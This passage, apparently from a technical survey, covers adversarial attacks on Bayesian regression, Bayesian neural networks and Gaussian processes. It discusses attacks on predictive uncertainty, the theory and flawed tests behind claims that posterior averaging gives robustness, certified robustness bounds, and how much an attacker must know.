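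The proof that the variance is finite assumes that the gradient of the log-likelihood is bounded, which isn't true of linear regression with normal noise. In a simulated regression where Arce and colleagues could calculate the exact gradient, their estimates appeared to centre on it. They chose the probabilities by rule of thumb. Even with unbiased gradients, the attacker may end at a poor local optimum, because the divergence is usually not convex in the input.

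### Why uncertainty is hard to change in a linear regression

An attacker who alters the input to a Bayesian linear regression can raise the epistemic part of the prediction's variance, $x^\top\Sigma_n x$, but not the noise variance $\sigma^2$.

With ten records, two independent features of variance 1, noise of variance 1 and normal priors of variance 1 on the coefficients, the matrix $\Sigma_n$ is roughly the identity matrix divided by 11. At the input (0.43, 0.33), the variance of the prediction is 1.03. If the posterior mean of the coefficients is (−1, 2), the attacker can keep the predicted mean fixed by moving the input at right angles to that vector, along (2, 1). A move of length 2 raises the variance to 1.58. Quadrupling the original variance takes a move of 5.3, well outside the training data, or about 54 with 1,000 records.

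Arce and colleagues attacked this input using ten simulated records and a target with four times the variance. Most of their attacks moved inputs away from the training data, as expected from the formula, but a change of size 1 did not reach the target. They also report raising the variance with 1,000 records when the two features had a correlation of about 0.98, because such data vary little in one direction. The predicted mean also shifted. With the settings they describe, moving the input by a distance of 2 should raise the variance by only a few per cent, so the large sample hinders the attacker more than the correlation helps.

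In the distribution attacks on real regressions, the target had twice the original mean and four times the original variance. For housing, the average divergence from the target fell from 4.00 to 0.82 with an input change of 0.2, and was 0.89 with a change of 0.5. The attack appears to have moved the prediction but left the stated uncertainty almost unchanged, as one would expect with 20,640 records. For normal distributions, matching the target's mean without changing the variance leaves a divergence of 0.81, close to the housing results. Arce and colleagues nonetheless take these results as evidence that the attack can manipulate predictive uncertainty. On the other two datasets, the divergence was still 8.4 and 15.8 with a change of 0.5.

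### A network that rates wine

Arce and colleagues next attacked a Bayesian neural network with three hidden neurons, whose posterior they sampled by MCMC. In their scenario, a winery reports 11 chemical measurements to a rating agency and misstates them slightly. A bottle of quality $y$ has a value of $e^{y^2/100}$ minus the production cost, so value rises steeply with quality. With the true measurements, the expected value was about 1.4. A change of 0.5 to the measurements raised it to the winery's target of 3. A one-step attack based on the sign method needed a larger change and gave less stable results.

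A distribution attack with a change of 0.7 shifted the mean and noticeably widened the distribution. The probability that the wine scored above 7.5 rose from almost zero to more than 0.9, so even an agency that looked at the whole distribution would have been badly misled.

The attacker was limited only in the size of the change, so some of the altered measurements may be impossible. With the total change across all features limited to 0.3, the winery lowered one measurement from 0.006 to −0.075. The wine's original measurements all lie between 0 and 1, which suggests that Arce and colleagues had rescaled the features to that range. If so, the new value is lower than any in the data, and a simple range check would catch it. That attack made most of its change to two measurements, and Arce and colleagues suggest that a defender could protect the most influential features from tampering.

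### Making digits look doubtful and letters look certain

Many systems refer an input to a human when the model's stated uncertainty is high. Arce and colleagues tested whether an attacker could defeat this safeguard. They trained a Bayesian neural network on MNIST digits and also showed it images of the letters A to J from the notMNIST dataset. A useful network should report low uncertainty for digits and high uncertainty for letters.

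The entropy of the predicted class probabilities, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, measures how uncertain a prediction is. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 2.30 when ten classes share it equally. A point attack targets an average, and entropy is not the average of a fixed quantity, so the attack has to target the class probabilities instead. If the label is written as a list of ten numbers, with a 1 for its class and 0 elsewhere, the average of that list under the model's prediction is the list of class probabilities. The attacker can then aim for 0.1 in every position. A distribution attack uses the same even split as its target distribution.

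On clean images, digits and letters had clearly different entropies. A change of 0.5 made the network highly uncertain about digits. Lowering the entropy of letters was harder, though the same change nearly erased the difference between the two groups. The distribution attack raised the entropy of digits more than the point attack did, and the two attacks lowered the entropy of letters about equally. When Arce and colleagues kept only the lowest-entropy images, as a filter would, accuracy on those images dropped sharply at every cut-off.

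Raising uncertainty was easier here than in linear regression because the attacker didn't have to move inputs away from the training data. A classifier's noise depends on the input, so an image halfway between a 3 and an 8 can have high entropy even if every network in the posterior agrees about it. If 100 networks each give two classes a probability of 0.5, the entropy of their averaged prediction is 0.69, the same as if half were certain of one class and half of the other. Only the disagreement in the second case is epistemic uncertainty. The experiment's measure doesn't distinguish the two cases, so part of the effect could also occur in a classical network.

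Arce and colleagues used a small digit network, with two hidden layers of ten neurons, and approximated its posterior by variational inference. This approximation tends to be too narrow, which may partly explain the network's failure. *Attacking Bayes* reports successful attacks on Bayesian networks with more accurate posteriors, including attacks on their ability to detect altered or unfamiliar inputs.

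An attack on a model's uncertainty can escape notice because it may leave most of the accuracy intact. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) tested a larger convolutional network without any defence on MNIST, allowing changes of size 2. Ordinary projected gradient descent cut accuracy from 96% to 6%. An attack that only tried to raise entropy left accuracy at 89%, but it raised the average negative log probability of the correct label from 0.12 to 0.41. In regression, the entropy attack also made the predictions much worse, raising the error on the wine data from 0.75 to 15.6, slightly more than projected gradient descent did.

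### Attacks on the stated confidence of other models

Most research on attacks against uncertainty studies classical networks. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) credits Galil and El-Yaniv with the first such attack, published in 2021, which requires the attacker to know the true labels. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), the attacker aims only to mislead the person or system that relies on the stated uncertainty, whether or not the predictions are right. Attacks with this single goal changed the uncertainty more than attacks that also had to cause errors.

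Studies of classical networks often find that raising confidence is easier than lowering it, the reverse of the digit experiment. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) reports this for an ordinary image classifier. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items, such as bank accounts linked by payments. The attacker in that study can add or remove links but must keep the predicted label unchanged.

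That restriction probably explains much of the difference. An attacker who lowers confidence moves an item towards the boundary between classes and must stop before crossing it, while one who raises confidence moves the item away from the boundary. Arce and colleagues let the label change, and they also tried to lower uncertainty on letters, which belong to none of the classes the network had learned. Their result resembles one from poisoning, where Carreau and colleagues found it easier to widen a posterior without moving its mean than to narrow it.

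In Dang and colleagues' experiments, a simple attack on confidence failed on 24 of 100 items, often because changing one link flipped the label. Their own method succeeded on all 100 and lowered confidence by 0.36. It penalises distance from an even split between classes, ranks links partly by the risk of flipping the label, and keeps several candidate graphs as it searches. They measured the damage by calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If an attacker lowered confidence to $1/K$ on every item without changing a label, the calibration error of a model with $K$ classes would be its accuracy minus $1/K$. For a model that is right 80% of the time on seven classes, that is 0.66. The highest error they measured after lowering confidence was 0.16, well below this limit.

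Training a classifier to resist altered inputs doesn't necessarily protect its uncertainty estimates. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared several such training methods on small colour photographs. One method raised average accuracy on clean and attacked images from 68.1% to 69.9%, but made the uncertainty estimates slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Under attack, three strong methods could answer only 18% to 26% of the images at a 5% error risk.

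Sournac and colleagues also trained a network that outputs a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over the class probabilities. The network has a single set of weights, so it isn't a Bayesian neural network, but its output includes a measure of how much evidence supports the prediction. During training they altered images to distort that evidence, and penalised the network for the resulting change in its output. The network did better than the existing methods on both accuracy and uncertainty. When they instead generated the training images with an ordinary attack on the label, accuracy was almost the same and the uncertainty measure was slightly better. The gain therefore came mainly from the penalty and the form of the output, rather than from aiming the attack at uncertainty.

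A model's owner may also distort its stated uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes how to train a classifier that reports low confidence in chosen regions of the input space while still giving the correct label there. A lender could use such a model to turn away a group of applicants on the grounds that their cases were too uncertain, and checking the model's accuracy would not reveal this.

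## Does averaging over a posterior protect against altered inputs?

A change to an image that fools one neural network may not fool another. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many networks, so their individual weaknesses might cancel out. The successful attacks by Arce and colleagues on digit classifiers don't rule this out, because those classifiers approximated the posterior with variational inference, and a more accurate approximation might cancel more of the weaknesses.

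### How weaknesses could cancel

Realistic digits make up a tiny part of the space of all possible 784-pixel images. Suppose they all lie on a flat surface in that space. Training then fixes a network's output on the surface but not off it, so two networks can agree everywhere on the surface while their outputs slope in opposite directions away from it. An attacker can fool either network by moving the input off the surface. But if the posterior gives both networks the same probability, their average output has no slope in that direction.

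Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, proved that this cancellation is exact in a limiting case. Let $v$ be a direction at right angles to the surface. At every point $x$ on the surface,

$$E\big[v^\top \nabla_x f_\theta(x) \,\big|\, D\big] = 0$$

The proof relies on the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network with independent normal priors is a Gaussian process. The posterior mean of a Gaussian process is a weighted sum of kernel values, $\sum_i a_i\,k(x, x_i)$. If the kernel is a function $g$ of the dot product of its two inputs, the slope of this sum along $v$ is

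$$\sum_i a_i\, g'(x^\top x_i)\; v^\top x_i$$

Every training input $x_i$ lies on the surface, so every $v^\top x_i$ is zero, which makes the slope zero. This holds no matter how few records there are.

The full result, that the expected gradient of the loss vanishes in every direction, depends on these assumptions:

- The training inputs and the input under attack lie on a linear subspace, meaning a flat surface through the origin, with fewer dimensions than the input space.
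- The network is infinitely wide, with independent zero-mean normal priors on its weights and biases.
- The resulting kernel depends on the inputs only through dot products or coordinate differences, as it does for most common network designs.
- The learner averages over the exact posterior, not an approximation.
- The network's output is smooth enough to have a gradient.
- The network fits the true function perfectly everywhere on the surface. This removes the slope along the surface, which the cancellation does not affect.

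The average slope vanishes, but its variance across the posterior generally doesn't, so each sampled network can remain vulnerable. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately on curved surfaces too. For many kernels, only nearby training inputs affect a prediction, and a small patch of a curved surface is almost flat.

### Linear regression with an unused feature

The effect can be seen in linear regression, without infinite networks. A dataset might have 100 records in which the first feature is 1 or −1 and the second is always 0. The outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance 1, and both weights have normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1. If the least-squares estimate of the first weight is 2, its posterior has mean 1.98 and variance 1/101. The records contain no information about the second weight, so its posterior is the same as its prior.

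At the input (1, 0), the predicted mean is 1.98 and the variance is 1.01. If an attacker raises the second feature to 0.5, the mean stays at 1.98 and the variance rises to 1.26, which might alert the user. A single parameter vector drawn from the posterior gives no such protection. If its second weight is 1, for example, the same change raises its prediction by 0.5.

A classical model fitted by gradient descent keeps its initial second weight, so it may be vulnerable as well. But ridge regression sets that weight to zero and predicts the same mean as the Bayesian learner. The prior therefore provides the protection in this example, and averaging adds only the higher variance. Averaging can do more in a neural network, where the output may change as inputs move off the surface, even with the most probable set of weights.

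The protection disappears if the second feature varies slightly. Suppose its value is either 0.1 or −0.1, independent of the first feature, and its true weight is 5. The feature moves the outcome by only half a standard deviation of the noise. With 100 records, the posterior mean of its weight is typically about 2.5, so raising the feature from 0 to 0.5 raises the prediction by 1.25. With 10,000 records, the posterior mean is about 4.95, and the same change raises the prediction by 2.48. More data makes the attack stronger because the posterior becomes more concentrated around a relationship observed only over a narrow range.

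Real images resemble this version more than the original. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are almost always black, but most other pixels vary, and thousands of handwritten digits don't all lie on one low-dimensional flat surface.

### A zero gradient is not the absence of a harmful input

Even if every assumption holds, the theorem describes the slope at the starting point, not the prediction further away. Consider a Gaussian process with the kernel $\exp(-\|x - x'\|^2)$ and a predicted mean of 2 at some point on the surface. Moving a distance $t$ off the surface adds $t^2$ to the squared distance from every training input, so the predicted mean becomes

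$$2e^{-t^2}$$

The mean prediction has zero slope at $t = 0$, as the theorem requires, but it falls to 1.56 at $t = 0.5$ and to 0.74 at $t = 1$. An attacker who follows the gradient from the original input therefore never moves, while one who starts projected gradient descent (PGD) from a random nearby point has a nonzero gradient to follow. The harm depends on the task. If the model classified inputs by the sign of this mean, no move off the surface could flip the label.

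Real networks also average a limited number of draws, so the cancellation is incomplete. Suppose there are 500 directions off the surface, and each sampled network has a random slope along each one, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An attacker who changes the input by 0.3 in every direction, with the best choice of signs, moves the output of one network by about 12. If the learner stores 50 sampled networks and reuses them for every prediction, the attacker can still move their average by about 1.7, because the small slopes that remain add up over 500 directions. Drawing new networks for every prediction would remove this weakness, because the attacker couldn't know which way the remaining slopes would point.

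Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge that the fast gradient sign method can succeed even when the gradient is extremely small, because it uses only the signs of the gradient.

### Experiments that seemed to show protection

Bortolussi and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data along a line in two dimensions. They sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), an MCMC method that uses gradients to make long moves through the parameter space. With 512 hidden neurons, the average slope off the line was as low as 0.013, compared with 0.123 for an ordinary network of the same size. With 16 neurons, it was 0.056, compared with 0.434 for the ordinary network. The ordinary networks also became flatter as they grew wider.

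They then attacked networks trained on MNIST, changing each pixel by at most a tenth of its range. PGD failed on 86% of the images for the HMC network, 51% for a network fitted by variational inference and 33% for an ordinary one. On unaltered images, the HMC network was less accurate, at 91% against 98%. On Fashion-MNIST, with half the permitted change, its advantage was smaller. PGD failed on 64% of the images for the HMC network and 41% for the ordinary one.

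In a comparison of more than 1,000 networks, the more accurate HMC networks also tended to be more robust, while for ordinary networks higher accuracy came with lower robustness. The Bayesian networks also did better than ordinary ones against ZOO, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem because ZOO estimates the gradient. If the output is flat around the original input, ZOO fails for the same reason as an attack that computes the gradient exactly.

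Another favourable result came from a much weaker test. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, altered pictures of German traffic signs using the gradients of an ordinary network. That network's accuracy fell to 2%, while the Bayesian networks stayed between 73% and 79% accurate on the same pictures. But they didn't attack the Bayesian networks directly. A second ordinary network might also have resisted changes designed for the first, but the comparison didn't include one.

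### How misleading gradients hide a weakness

Evaluators of classical networks already distrusted failed gradient attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference. Seven worked by making gradients useless to the attacker, intentionally or not. The gradients could be missing or wrong, vary randomly between runs, or shrink to nothing in a very deep computation. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, using attacks that worked around these obstacles.

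They also listed five warning signs that an attack is failing because of bad gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attacker who sees only the model's answers does better than one who knows the whole model.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still sometimes fails.
- Random search finds harmful inputs that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

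A model that shows none of these signs may still have misleading gradients, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They studied defences that inject random noise into a network, whose apparent robustness often comes largely from misleading gradients. Bayesian neural networks add similar randomness when they draw new weights for each prediction.

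### Errors in the earlier tests

*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) checked the code behind several claims that Bayesian networks are naturally robust. One set came from Bortolussi, Carbone and their co-authors, who published MNIST results in 2020 and 2022. An HMC network reportedly kept 96.0% accuracy under the one-step sign method and 97.0% under PGD. PGD is the stronger attack but reduced accuracy slightly less, which is the first of the warning signs above.

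Feng and colleagues found three problems in that code. Some networks produced such large scores that the computer rounded the gradients to zero for many images. The code also applied the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, to numbers that were already probabilities. If a network gives one of ten digits a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest evenly, a second softmax lowers the 0.99 to 0.23. This flattens the differences between classes and weakens the attack. Finally, the code averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses, although the victim classifies images by averaging the networks' predictions.

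That last mistake can send an attacker in the wrong direction. Suppose that three sampled networks each give the true class of an image a probability of 0.9, that there are two classes, and that the attacker can afford either of these changes:

| Change | Probabilities of the true class | Average probability | Loss of the averaged prediction | Average of the three losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 2.37 |
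| B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

An attacker who maximises the average loss picks change A, which badly fools one network but leaves the Bayesian learner's answer correct. Because the loss is logarithmic, it keeps rising as the fooled network becomes more wrong, even though this hardly affects the averaged prediction. An attacker who maximises the loss of the averaged prediction picks change B, which makes the Bayesian learner answer incorrectly.

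Feng and colleagues corrected the errors and allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The one-step attack then reduced the HMC network's accuracy to 11.6%, and PGD reduced it to 2.2%. PGD reduced the accuracy of the network fitted by variational inference to 0.07%. This limit was three times as large as in the experiment where PGD failed on 86% of images, so these results don't show how that network would perform at the smaller limit.

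Other claims failed for similar reasons. In 2018, Smith and Gal reported that a Bayesian network's epistemic uncertainty could help detect altered pictures of cats and dogs. Their code processed the clean, noisy and altered pictures in separate groups, so the network could use each group's statistics to tell them apart. The code also clipped pixel values from a scale of 0 to 255 to between 0 and 1, which made the noisy comparison pictures nearly identical. With these errors fixed, detection was no better than chance. A 2021 defence by Zhang and colleagues was tested against attacks computed on one randomly chosen network instead of on the average over networks.

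### New attacks on four kinds of Bayesian network

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with four methods: HMC, variational inference over the weights, variational inference over the functions the network computes, and Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout randomly switches off neurons and treats the resulting networks as draws from a posterior. The attacker knew the whole model and took 40 PGD steps, using ten posterior draws at each step to increase the loss of the averaged prediction.

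Feng and colleagues also tested whether the networks' uncertainty was still useful. In one test, half of the images were clean and half were altered. The attacker first changed the predicted label, then used another 40 steps to lower the uncertainty. In the other test, half of the images came from an unfamiliar dataset, and the attacker altered only those images to make the network more certain. In both tests, the network rejected a growing share of the images, starting with the most uncertain. The score was its accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over the rejection rates. A perfect detector would score about 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that always rejected the wrong images 12.5%.

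The table shows the results for a small convolutional network on MNIST, with all figures in per cent.

| Method | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, one-step attack | Accuracy, PGD | Score with altered images | Score with unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3 | 21.4 | 0.6 | 60.2 | 47.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4 | 10.2 | 0.5 | 27.3 | 20.0 |
| Variational, weights | 99.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 20.3 | 18.0 |
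| Variational, functions | 99.3 | 41.9 | 0.6 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Ordinary network | 99.3 | 37.2 | 1.1 | not tested | not tested |

None of the Bayesian networks withstood PGD, and none did better than the ordinary network. Results were similar on Fashion-MNIST, where PGD reduced the accuracy of the Bayesian versions of the same network to between 5% and 7%, and that of the ordinary one to 8%. On small colour photographs, it reduced the accuracy of larger Bayesian networks to between 4% and 5%. All of these accuracies are below the 10% that random guessing would achieve.

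HMC preserved some useful uncertainty. Its score of 60.2% with altered MNIST images is better than random rejection, although Feng and colleagues describe all four methods as failing. On Fashion-MNIST its score fell to 41.3%, still well above the other methods' 24% to 29%. The attack on unfamiliar images lowered every method's score to below 50%, from about 84% on MNIST without an attack. For the three approximate methods, an attack that aimed only to change the label had already made predictions on altered images look more certain than those on clean ones.

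Feng and colleagues chose large changes, 0.3 per pixel, because ordinary networks fail completely at that size. When they tried smaller changes, the results depended heavily on the random seed and the training settings, but the Bayesian networks had no marked advantage. The HMC network had only about 100,000 parameters, since sampling a much larger one takes a supercomputer, so it is still unknown how robust large networks with accurate posteriors are.

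Feng and colleagues accept the theorem, and these results don't contradict it. Their networks had finite width, averaged a limited number of draws and learned from images that don't lie on a flat surface. The experiments show that the theorem's conclusion doesn't carry over to such networks.

Arce and colleagues' 2025 attacks on undefended Bayesian networks support the same view. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) reports that a posterior designed to account for altered inputs was consistently more robust than the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Averaging over the ordinary posterior was therefore not the most robust option, even in a linear model, where the posterior is exact.

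### Attacks on Gaussian processes

Gaussian processes might seem harder to fool, because altering an input could raise their uncertainty and so make the change detectable. *How Wrong Am I?* (Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues, 2017) gave early support to this idea, finding that even simple limits on uncertainty rejected altered inputs in many settings.

A year later, some of the same researchers designed an attack to get past such limits. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, looked for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes a two-class Gaussian process both wrong and sure of itself:

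$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{confidence}(x+\delta) > 0.95, \quad \text{uncertainty}(x+\delta) \le \text{uncertainty}(x)$$

The attack changed the label every time on spam data and on pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, although confidence in the wrong class often stopped just short of the limit, at about 0.948. Keeping the uncertainty low required only slightly larger changes to the input. For MNIST 3s and 8s, the average size of the change rose from 0.029 to 0.030.

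A Gaussian process is most uncertain far from its training inputs, whichever class those inputs belong to. An attacker who moves an input towards training inputs of the wrong class can therefore change the predicted label without raising the uncertainty. This resembles the mimicry component of the attack on support vector machines.

Bayesian neural networks also misclassified the altered inputs, often with high confidence and low uncertainty. Grosse and colleagues conclude that confidence and uncertainty measures can't serve as a defence. Their tests were small, with two classes at a time and a Gaussian process trained on 750 examples, but one reliable attack is enough to defeat a defence that simply rejects inputs above an uncertainty threshold.

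### Proving that no harmful input exists

Gaussian processes are simple enough that researchers can sometimes prove a prediction is safe. These proofs cover every input in a region, so they don't depend on where an attacker starts or whether the gradient is useful.

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, considered a function drawn at random from the posterior. They bounded the probability that its value drops by more than $\delta$ anywhere in a region around the input:

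$$P(\text{drop} > \delta \text{ somewhere in the region}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{\eta^2}{2\xi}\right)$$

$\xi$ is the largest variance, within the region, of the difference between the function's value at the original input and its value at another point. $\eta$ is $\delta$ minus both the largest drop in the posterior mean and an allowance for how much the function can vary across the region. The bound applies only if $\eta$ is positive. With $\delta = 0.5$, total deductions of 0.2 and $\xi = 0.01$, the probability is at most 0.011. If a larger region raises the deductions to 0.4 and $\xi$ stays the same, the bound rises to 0.61, which is of little use.

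Checking points one at a time can be badly misleading. Cardelli and colleagues give the example of ten independent points, each safe with probability 0.85. The probability that all ten are safe is only about 0.20.

They also measured how much the uncertainty can rise near an MNIST image, using Gaussian processes that correspond to infinitely wide networks. The ratio of the highest nearby variance to the variance at the image itself grew with more training images, which should make altered images easier to detect. Adding layers quickly reduced this ratio to a low level, so a limit on uncertainty may detect altered images less well in deeper networks.

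The bound by Cardelli and colleagues is about individual functions, whereas users normally act on the averaged prediction. Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, covered that case. For a common type of two-class Gaussian process, the probability of the positive class at an input with posterior mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + s^2}}\right)$$

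where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Suppose that $\mu$ is at least 0.5 everywhere in the region and $s^2$ is at most 1. The probability is then at least 0.64, so no input in the region can change the label.

If the lower bound on $\mu$ is −0.1 instead, either a harmful input exists or the bound is too loose. The algorithm then splits the region in two, computes tighter bounds for each part and drops the parts that can't contain the lowest probability. It also evaluates the model at actual points, so it can find harmful inputs as well as rule them out. Patanè and colleagues proved that it gets as close as desired to the true minimum in a finite number of steps. But in the worst case the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of features, and on images they analysed selected features instead of every pixel.

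Another guarantee applies when an attacker can change only a limited number of features, rather than move the input only a limited distance. *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (2019) derives such a guarantee for confident misclassifications and reports a classifier that was both accurate and provably robust. The guarantee is based only on the mean of the Gaussian process, not its variance.

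Patanè and colleagues also compared two ways of approximating the posterior. On all four of their datasets, expectation propagation gave more robust classifiers than the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the posterior's peak. They take this as evidence that a more accurate posterior makes a Gaussian process more robust. HMC was similarly better at preserving useful uncertainty under attack, but in the tests by Feng and colleagues it did nothing to protect the labels.

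## How much must an attacker know about a Bayesian learner, and what does the attack cost?

The proofs for Gaussian processes hold even if the attacker knows the whole model. Most attacks on Bayesian learners also assume the attacker knows the whole model, but a real attacker often has to design the attack on a substitute. Attacks designed this way often work against classical models.

### Why attacks transfer between classical models

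Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what this depends on. Suppose the attacker moves an input a distance $\varepsilon$ along the gradient of the substitute's loss $\hat\ell$. If the real model's loss $\ell$ is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla\hat\ell^\top\nabla\ell}{\|\nabla\hat\ell\|} = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell\|\cos\alpha$$

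where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two gradients. The attack therefore does most damage when the real model is sensitive to its inputs and the two gradients point in nearly the same direction. It also matters how much the substitute's loss changes when the attacker retrains it on fresh data. An unstable loss has local optima that the real model may not share.

A substitute can be quite wrong and still let the attacker reach the boundary with only a slightly larger move. The linear classifier with weights (2, −1) gave the input (2, 1) a score of 2, and an attacker who knew the weights had to move the input 0.89 to reach the boundary. An attacker using a substitute with weights (1, −1), whose cosine with the true weights is 0.95, has to move it 0.94.

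Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s using 5,900 images, and the substitutes using another 5,900. Cutting the substitutes' data to 20% barely reduced the errors the attacks caused. Strongly regularised substitutes worked better than weakly regularised ones of the same type, because their losses were smoother and more stable.

For poisoning attacks, the best substitute model was usually regularised about as strongly as the real model. Some poison designed on a substitute did more damage than poison designed on the real model, because the search found a better local optimum. On a small set of face images, however, the substitute's regularisation made no significant difference.

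Averaging many models did not reliably prevent attacks from transferring. Attacks designed on other models fooled random forests with small changes to the digits. For example, one tree tested whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Such an attack changes nearly every pixel, so it is likely to cross a threshold in most trees. The forests were much more robust on Android malware, where the attacker could change only a few features.

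### What the prior hides

The white-box attacker in Naveiro and colleagues' work knows the data, the prior, the likelihood and, when attacking a decision, the utility function. An attacker who can delete records can usually read them too, but may not know the prior, the likelihood, the utility function or the method of inference.

The prior is usually the least valuable of these. In Bayesian linear regression with noise of variance 1, the posterior mean of the coefficients is

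$$m = (\Lambda_0 + X^\top X)^{-1}(\Lambda_0\mu_0 + X^\top y)$$

where $\mu_0$ is the prior mean and $\Lambda_0$ the inverse of the prior covariance. The data terms grow with every record, while the prior terms stay fixed. In the example with twenty measurements, the prior variance of 100 gives the prior as much weight as a hundredth of a measurement. Even a prior variance of 1 would count as only one measurement.

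The prior may matter even less for choosing which records to attack. In that example, a record's influence on the mean was $v\,(x_i - m)$. The prior affects $v$ and $m$ but not the ranking of records by influence, so an attacker who wants to lower the mean would delete the same records under any normal prior, starting with the highest measurement.

Carreau and colleagues found something similar when they attacked the coefficient for the number of rooms in a house. The chosen records were similar whether the attacker assumed the horseshoe prior or a very weak normal prior. The researchers then tested each attack on learners with other priors, including informative ones with mean 3.0. The table shows the posterior mean of the coefficient after 30 changes.

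| Prior the attacker assumed | Horseshoe learner | Weak-prior learner | Informative learner, variance 0.1 | Informative learner, variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.21 | 3.15 | 3.14 | 3.10 |
| Horseshoe | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.59 |
| Weak | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 1.49 |
| Informative | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 1.38 |

In the bottom row, the attacker assumed a variance of 0.1 for the first three learners and 0.01 for the last.

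Assuming the wrong prior weakened the attack very little. Against the horseshoe learner, attacks that assumed the wrong prior moved the coefficient closer to zero than the attack that assumed the correct one, although the posterior as a whole ended slightly further from the target. The learner's own prior mattered more, and when its variance was 0.01, the coefficient kept about half its clean value.

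The prior mean of 3.0 was close to the clean estimate, so the prior pulled the poisoned estimate back towards the right answer. Carreau and colleagues count this as an argument for informative priors, but an equally confident prior centred on zero would have helped the attacker.

All these learners used a normal likelihood, and the attacker knew it. Assuming the wrong likelihood could be a worse mistake, because the attacker chooses records by their log-likelihoods. A record's influence on the estimate keeps growing with its distance from the fit under normal noise, but not under a heavy-tailed noise model. An attacker who wrongly assumed normal noise might therefore waste deletions on outliers that already had little effect on the estimate.

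An attacker who targets a close decision also needs accurate knowledge of the utility function. In the radon study, the attack lowered the expected health cost to 1,976, just below the remedial work's cost of 2,000. If the work had really cost 1,950, the regulator would still have ordered it. Naveiro and colleagues aimed for a safety margin of 50, but the seven deletions achieved only 24.

### Wine ratings with missing information

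Arce and colleagues tested attackers with partial knowledge on their wine-rating network. In this attack, a winery misreports chemical measurements to try to raise the network's expected value for a bottle from about 1.4 to 3. The table shows how far the value ended from the target when the winery could change the measurements by up to 0.5.

| What the attacker lacked | Distance from the target |
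|---|---|
| Nothing | Close to 0 |
| The network's architecture | Close to 0 |
| The 4 least predictive of the 11 features | 0.43 |
| Two thirds of the training data | 0.73 |
| The 4 most predictive features | 1.36 |

The attack was almost as effective when the attacker didn't know the architecture. By contrast, changes designed on an ordinary network did little harm to the Bayesian traffic-sign classifiers of Pang and colleagues. The winery's substitute was a Bayesian network, which may explain part of the difference, though the tasks also differed greatly.

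Arce and colleagues call the attack reasonably effective even without the best features. That seems generous, since the value started about 1.6 from the target and the attack moved it only about 15% of the way there. Each figure also summarises only four runs from slightly different starting points. When the winery tried to reshape the whole predictive distribution, lacking the best features was again the only gap in its knowledge that badly weakened the attack.

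Secrecy protected the learner more in a simulated linear regression. The attacker had a different dataset from the same source and assumed a prior variance of ½ instead of 1. With small changes to the input, the attack worked about as well as one with full knowledge, but with changes larger than 0.3 it was much less effective.

An attacker who wants the victim to make a particular prediction needs a substitute model with the right scale as well as the right direction. Suppose the victim's posterior mean is (−1, 2), the substitute's estimate of it is (−0.8, 1.8), and the attacker wants to raise the prediction at (0.5, 0) to 3. With a budget of 0.5, the attack raises the victim's prediction by 1.117, compared with 1.118 under full knowledge. With no limit, the attacker stops when the substitute predicts 3, but the victim then predicts 3.36. A larger budget can't correct this error unless the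 attacker sees the victim's output.

In the same regression, Arce and colleagues found no successful grey-box attack on the predictive uncertainty, however large the change. Epistemic uncertainty depends on where the victim's training inputs lie, and a substitute dataset may be sparse in different places. But uncertainty in linear regression was hard to change even for an attacker with full knowledge, so this result is weak evidence about other models.

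An attacker who can't decide between several possible models can attack their average:

$$\pi(y \mid x', D) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \pi(y \mid x', D, M_k)$$

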